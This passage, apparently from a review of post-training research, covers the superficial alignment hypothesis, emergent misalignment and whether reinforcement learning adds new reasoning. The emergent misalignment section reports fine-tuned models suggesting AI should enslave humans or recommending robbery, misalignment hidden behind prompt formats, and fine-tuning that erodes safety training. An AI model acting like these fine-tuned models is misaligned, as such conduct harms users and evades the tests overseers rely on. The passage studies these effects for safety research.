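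Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. LIMA and URIAL can be seen as two ways of looking for short programs. The approach also shows that some measures overstate how much fine-tuning adds. Earlier work had compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about 1 bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3's 3 billion weights. The whole GSM8K training set takes up only about 30 million bits.

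Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared an untrained network, the pretrained model and the fully post-trained model. For Olmo3-7B, their programs' best GSM8K score was 1.1 percent with the untrained network and 67.6 percent with the pretrained model. The training examples were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the pretrained weights. But getting the best score from the pretrained model took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for Olmo3-7B and about 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3. After post-training, both models gained very little from programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes).

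Post-training therefore made the ability much easier to bring out. It also raised the maximum score, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K for SmolLM3. Both results call for some caution because both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain why the post-trained models needed so little help.

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so all these lengths are upper bounds. Nobody can realistically estimate GSM8K's complexity without a model, so how much information a model contains about it remains unknown.

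Under this definition, the rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues point to don't contradict the hypothesis, because a model can reach a fairly high score with very little added information and still need far more for the last few points. But the definition doesn't specify how long the program can be, or how low the score, before the adaptation stops counting as superficial. Researchers can therefore measure how the score changes with program length, but they can't call the hypothesis simply true or false. A small amount of information can also change a model's behavior greatly. For example, an instruction of only a few words can make a model answer every question falsely.

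### A thin layer over old abilities

If fine-tuning adds little information, the old abilities might still be present in the network afterwards, even when the model no longer shows them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this with small transformers that counted letters. In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count mainly the letter "a" in a string. The team then fine-tuned it to count "b", using only strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a". Two rules fit these data:

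```
def count_b(text): return text.count("b")
def shortcut(text): return text.count("a") + 1
```

When pretraining had almost never involved counting "b", the model learned something like the shortcut. It did well on strings with one more "b" than "a" and badly on others. It also stopped giving correct answers when asked to count "a", so its outputs suggested it had lost that ability. But a probe could still read the number of "a"s from its activations, and the model could count "a" again after the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons. They use the term "wrapper" for the part that fine-tuning had added.

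They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, 12 percent of stories still had a twist after the first fine-tuning, and this rose to 56 percent after 30 steps of retraining. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent in that time. After 3,000 steps it had caught up.

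The rapid return suggests that fine-tuning had mostly suppressed the ability. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a safe model for an unrelated purpose might remove its safety training in the same way. How far this applies to large models is uncertain, because the experiments used small models and simple tasks, and the old ability survived best when the learning rate was low. With a higher rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed which letters the network's attention picked out.

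In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of larger models, including Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They measured how similarly the two versions arrange the same inputs in each layer, with 1 meaning that the arrangements match. In the largest model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. When the team fine-tuned models themselves, the weights also changed most in the last layers.

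One would expect this if fine-tuning mainly changed how a model phrases its output, because the last layers turn the internal state into a choice of words. But training the layers that change most doesn't necessarily help most. When Zhao and colleagues trained small adapters on mathematics, OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5 percent of GSM8K problems with adapters in an intermediate fifth of its layers, compared with 28 percent with adapters in every layer. Training only the last fifth worked poorly in the model with 1 billion weights, the only one for which they report that result.

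The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions to see which ones mattered. In the examples they give, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to assign a function to any block. The middle layers could still have changed in important ways despite their high similarity, because that similarity is an average over whole texts and thousands of neurons. In Jain and colleagues' small models, a change in a handful of neurons was enough to hide an ability.

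## How fine-tuning on insecure code changes answers to unrelated questions

InstructGPT's training examples were almost all in English, yet the model could also follow instructions in French. Harmful behavior can also spread beyond the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Researchers call such behavior misaligned because it conflicts with human values, and they call its unexpected spread emergent misalignment.

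### The experiment and its controls

The training set consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a vulnerability. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80 percent of the time. It gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Science Media Centre Spain lists Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, among the other models affected.

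The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent.

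Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. The first learned to write secure code in response to the same requests and showed no broad misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The second learned to write the same insecure code, but the users in its training data explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what a reply implies about its writer, because supplying flawed code on request doesn't require bad intentions.

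Later experiments showed that this second control works well for GPT-4o but not for every model. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did not find the original contrast in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model. Versions trained on unrequested insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and those trained on requested insecure code gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

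### What the coding examples leave open

The fine-tuning loss covers only replies to coding requests. A model that writes insecure code but answers other questions as before therefore has the same loss as one that writes the same code and gives malicious answers to other questions. As with the rules for addition, the examples don't determine which of the two mappings the model learns.

General misalignment may be easier to learn than misalignment confined to the training topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work which found that training reaches the general solution more efficiently and stably. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with much better answers to other questions. They tested only one model and one dataset,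 so other methods may still find a narrower solution.

### Characters learned in pretraining

In the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to represent what kind of person is writing or speaking, because this helps it predict how the text continues. A careful engineer's text continues differently from a swindler's or a fictional villain's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes the helpful assistant as one such character, which post-training selects and refines. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from formats to characters. In this account, training a model to give a certain reply to a request makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

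Bayes' rule makes the idea more precise:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) · P(character)

Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 99.9 percent to a careful assistant and 0.1 percent to a malicious one. The careful assistant leaves an undisclosed flaw in 1 percent of its code and the malicious one in 50 percent. After one flawed reply, the probability of the malicious assistant rises to 4.8 percent, after two to 71 percent, and after three to 99 percent. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants are about equally likely to supply it, so the flawed replies hardly change the probabilities.

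These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation. If it did, 6,000 examples would raise the probability of a malicious assistant almost to 1, but most of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions remained acceptable. This could mean that the model still assigns much of the probability to the careful assistant, or that the character it adopts behaves badly only some of the time.

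The account also fits some harmless cases. Marks and colleagues describe a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century. In another case, researchers fine-tuned a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues are still unsure how completely characters explain what AI assistants do.

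### Looking for the characters inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice.

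"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satire, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen more than a single villainous persona.

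Wang and colleagues propose that these features grow because they make the bad replies in the training data more likely and so reduce the loss. The same features also affect other answers. The team found that training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had a stronger effect than training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

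"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" rules out the explanation that fine-tuning only erases safety training. If it did, a model that had never had safety training should be much less affected, but a version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned to a similar degree. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also misaligned o3-mini, whose chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward carries much less information than a full reply, the researchers think such training may draw on a representation the model already has.

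Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad examples. Randomly chosen features that fine-tuning had strengthened almost never had this effect. In a million web documents, the features that controlled misalignment responded to stories about villains and domination.

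Such stories may supply the character, but Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content reliably caused it. The subject matter is therefore not enough on its own, and the question-and-answer form or the wording of generated text also seems to matter.

However, human-written text can also have this effect. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the most downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused broad misalignment. Even the most upvoted answers caused some, which suggests part of the effect may come from further fine-tuning itself rather than from bad examples.

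Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same replies twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing them also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the intervention did not block the misaligned answers alone. Because Qwen2.5-14B had already been through post-training, the experiment can't show that pretraining created these directions.

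### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

If fine-tuning simply replaced the assistant with a malicious character, the change should appear about equally on all kinds of questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it does not. They recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning and measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt:

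distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the vector of activations for the test prompt, c is the average vector for the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before computing this figure, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

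Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code with the same content, reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

These results are strong evidence against a complete switch in character, but they are consistent with a more limited change. A model may give more weight to a malicious character on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data and remain the helpful assistant on other prompts. This explanation makes weaker predictions, however, because it doesn't specify which prompts count as similar.

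Dubiński and colleagues found extreme cases of such dependence. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations during fine-tuning, then asked the eight usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary question | Answer in a Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
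| GPT-4o | 20 | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A test with only ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of this. Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign of such hidden effects when they trained GPT-4o on data that was only 5 percent bad. The model scored zero on their misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active.

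### How well the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result with GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. With both seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Three others showed the effect with one seed.

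The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill being taught. In the other two, stopping early kept 75 and 87 percent. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions are not available, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the skill.

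Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. This is a reasonable reading of the coding results, but bad medical advice made all 12 models significantly misaligned, and stopping early never both prevented this and kept 90 percent of the trained skill. The medical examples are closer in content than the coding examples to test questions about safety and harm. A model that shows no significant effect may also still have changed. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

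How quickly a misaligned model can recover is less certain than early results suggested. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the measured misalignment from GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar initial result in Qwen2.5-14B trained on risky financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and it stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. They did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so how much length affected that result is unknown.

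Another difficulty is that a single rate says little about what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. For each behavior it computes

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If deceptive answers rise from 50 to 75 percent, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has gone half the way to its maximum. The team excluded test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data.

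In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions correlated well with the average change across behaviors (rank correlation 0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the original questions, yet their average shift in discrimination was 0.18. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

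Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed overall, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion weights. These results don't directly conflict, because the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion weights. But Li and colleagues got harmful answers from models with 27 to 32 billion weights after training them on insecure code, so there is probably no fixed threshold. The three groups used different test prompts and training settings.

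### Compared with editing one function

The basic finding holds despite these challenges. Three groups have reported broad misalignment in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, and several have produced it in other models by training them on bad advice. But there is no general rate of misalignment, and how far it spreads depends on the model, the format of the examples, the length of training and the questions used to measure it.

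In an ordinary program, writing code and answering questions might be separate functions:

```
def write_code(request): ...
def answer_question(question): ...
```

In a language model, the same weights contribute to writing code and answering unrelated questions, and nobody has a complete list of the prompts that a change to those weights will affect. In an ordinary program, adding a security flaw to one function's output leaves another function unchanged unless the two share code or data, and a programmer can check the source code to find which other outputs may change. For language models, activations recorded before fine-tuning allow only partial predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these activations explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

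Repairing a model is also different from repairing a program, where a programmer can correct the faulty function and leave the rest alone. Developers can restore the model's old weights, but this also removes anything useful it learned in fine-tuning. If they continue training instead, they may correct the behavior only on the prompts they test. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python template, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

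## How much reinforcement learning adds to what pretraining supplied

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, did far better than GPT-4 on rare ciphers and acronyms. Reinforcement learning may produce such gains by teaching a model to find solutions it couldn't find after pretraining, or by making it more reliable at producing solutions it already found occasionally. Average scores rise in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

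### Counting a problem as solved after many attempts

Researchers therefore let models try each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 percent and a pass@256 of 99.4 percent. If its chance of success is zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

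A model's pass@k on a test is the average over its problems, so one model can score higher than another at small k and lower at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 2 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 2 to 40 percent, but its pass@256 falls from 99.4 to 50 percent.

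To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n replies to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. With four replies, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct reply, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, but many sampling procedures discard the least likely tokens, which makes some replies impossible.

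### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other developers had trained directly from them by reinforcement learning. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompts, without worked examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

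The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The team found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

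The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it at several points. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
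| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning more than doubled the model's single-attempt score on new problems but hardly changed the share it solved within 256 attempts. The next 300 steps mostly helped with the training problems, where the single-attempt score rose by another 16 points, compared with 3 points on new problems. Over the same 300 steps, the share of new problems solved within 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points.

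On MATH500, a set of easier problems, the base model solved 96.2 percent within 256 attempts. After 150 training steps, the trained model solved 97.2 percent, and models trained with five other reinforcement learning algorithms also scored slightly above the base model. By step 450, the first model's score had dropped to 95.4 percent. The base model therefore does not always do better when given many attempts, and in this experiment its advantage grew as training went on.

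Results on individual problems are similar. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of which it had also solved before. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's replies about as high an average probability per token as the replies it was most likely to write itself. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. But two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can stay high even when one step is very unlikely. In a 500-token solution, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises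 the average loss by only 0.02, yet the base model would take that step about once in 10,000 attempts.

### Why training on a model's own replies can narrow its range

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from replies it has written. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, samples eight replies per problem and drops the group if all eight get the same score. If each reply has a 2 percent chance of being correct, about 15 percent of groups contain at least one correct reply. If the chance is 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups do, so the hardest problems contribute almost nothing to training.

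Every update that makes one way of solving a problem more likely takes probability away from other replies. If a method that becomes rarer is the only one that works on some other problem, the model may no longer solve that problem. To test whether a general loss of variety explained their results, Yue and colleagues sampled from the trained model with more randomness, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved the trained model's scores slightly, but the base model still did better when both had many attempts at each problem.

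They argue that pretraining both makes this kind of learning possible and limits it. A program learning to play Go can start from random moves because the number of legal moves is manageable. A language model starting from random tokens would practically never write a correct proof, so it needs a base model that already writes sensible mathematics. But replies that differ greatly from what the base model usually writes are mostly nonsense and score zero, so training tends to keep the model close to its original behavior.

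Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions doesn't have this limit, because the examples can contain steps that the model would rarely write. In the same study, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k shown.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Checking only the final answer can exaggerate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of 64 percent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest questions. Among the GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning, compared with 23 out of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the base model had such a solution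 for 5 out of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Some of the base model's successes therefore came from correct reasoning, but this check covered few problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied such a check on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. For example, a model might write 256 replies to a problem, of which five have the right answer but only one of those five also has correct reasoning. Its pass@64 would be 77 percent and its CoT-Pass@64 would be 25 percent.

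The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Another language model checked each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The team also read some solutions by hand and confirmed that the base model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

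The trained model's lead was less apparent on two easier tests, where the base model could reason correctly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because many of that test's problems concern physics, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one pair of models and depends on an imperfect checker. Still, it shows that pass@k on competition answers can overstate a base model's ability to reason correctly.

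They also explain why a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody scores. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and q the share of replies with correct reasoning. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean score is qα + (1 − q)β. Subtracting it gives the average advantage for each kind of reply:

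correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)

faulty reasoning: −q(α − β)

If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and q is 0.3, these are +0.49 and −0.21, so training makes correct reasoning more common on average. The published version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which doesn't change the signs.

This argument partly supports the view it is meant to answer, because the formula describes how training makes existing correct reasoning more likely, not how the first example of it arises. If q is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Training also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right answer, since that reasoning has a positive advantage too. When Wen and colleagues ran such training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of its replies still contained faulty reasoning.

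### Longer training and help from a teacher

Some researchers suspect that most experiments stop too early or use too narrow a set of problems. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found new patterns of reasoning after training but also some loss on pass@k. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reports significant gains up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The programming result is important evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

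These results suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts. But more training did not always help. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the score for 256 attempts was lowest at the end of the longest run.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide the missing signal on the hardest problems. They first had the model make three sets of 256 attempts at each training problem, and sorted the problems by how long the first success took. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model rarely solved and ten that it had not solved at all. The team fine-tuned the model on these solutions and continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the procedure three times.

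The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its effect varied widely. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent, but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, which was more than the new method achieved.

Before the curriculum, the five models together left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. Afterward they could solve 226 of these, but 350 problems were unsolved in total, so the models must have failed on 38 that they could solve before.

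There are reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution:

- The counts don't fully agree with the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported scores imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training and 42 afterwards, while the counts are 86 and 38.
- Some of the starting scores look too low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt, compared with 34.5 percent in Yue and colleagues' tests. The model that Wen and colleagues trusted to check competition mathematics scored zero on the first attempt at the 2024 AIME. If formatting or length limits held the scores down, some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

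The method combines reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions, which could introduce steps that the model would not have found. Cai and colleagues say this is the purpose of the design. Their results suggest that a few dozen well-chosen solutions can give reinforcement learning a useful starting point, which agrees with the earlier finding that learning from a stronger model extends what the base model can do.

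### Making a solution likelier and making it possible

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts. For a ten-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would take about 10^50 attempts. Such a success would not show that a random number generator is able to solve the problem, so a claim about what pretraining supplied must specify the number of attempts allowed, much as a claim about task complexity must specify a program length.

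Training that only makes existing steps more likely can still let a model find new solutions within a fixed number of attempts. Suppose a problem requires two independent ideas, each of which the base model uses 1 percent of the time. The model then finds the full solution about once in 10,000 attempts, so it has only a 2.5 percent chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems that need just one of the ideas teaches the model to use each of them half the time, its chance of combining them rises to 25 percent per attempt. This may be why the choice of training problems matters so much in these experiments.

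The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. An agent that must get 20 steps right, with a 50 percent chance at each, completes the task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per step to 99 percent, the agent completes the task 82 percent of the time. Calling this merely better sampling would be accurate for each step, but it would understate how much more often the agent completes the whole task.

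The practical value of raising a model's success rate depends largely on whether anyone can check the answers. If a test suite or proof checker can pick out a correct reply among 256, a base model with a 2 percent success rate is already useful, and reinforcement learning mainly saves computation. A person who asks for medical advice once gets a single reply and can't check it, so an increase from 2 to 80 percent matters much more. A low success rate can also hide dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, a short test will probably miss the ability, and later training could make success common.

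### What the published loss curves show

All these experiments used fairly small open models. The largest developers published little about how pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute to their strongest models until late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic then released their figures after a discussion of using pretraining loss to limit the pace of AI development prompted them to do so.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code, which OpenAI kept out of their training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response by Anthropic's chief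 science officer, gives Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Comparing the loss with a model's final abilities therefore gives a rough idea of what post-training contributes.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is an index that Anthropic uses to rate models' general ability:

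| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted the code almost equally well, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted the code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with about the same loss.

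This is strong evidence that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how capable a finished model is. It doesn't settle the debate about base models, because none of these figures measures what GPT-4o's base model could do in 256 attempts. Better supervised fine-tuning or o3's much longer chains of thought may also account for some of the 22 points.

Models seem to have improved for years without much change in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

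The loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post by the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Such numbers look small because they are averages per token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 40 and 47 percent for the true next token. The difference compounds with each token, so the later model gives a 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

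In Anthropic's figures, too, models with lower loss are more capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. But post-training kept changing during 2026, so we can't tell from either company's curve how much of the recent progress is due to pretraining.

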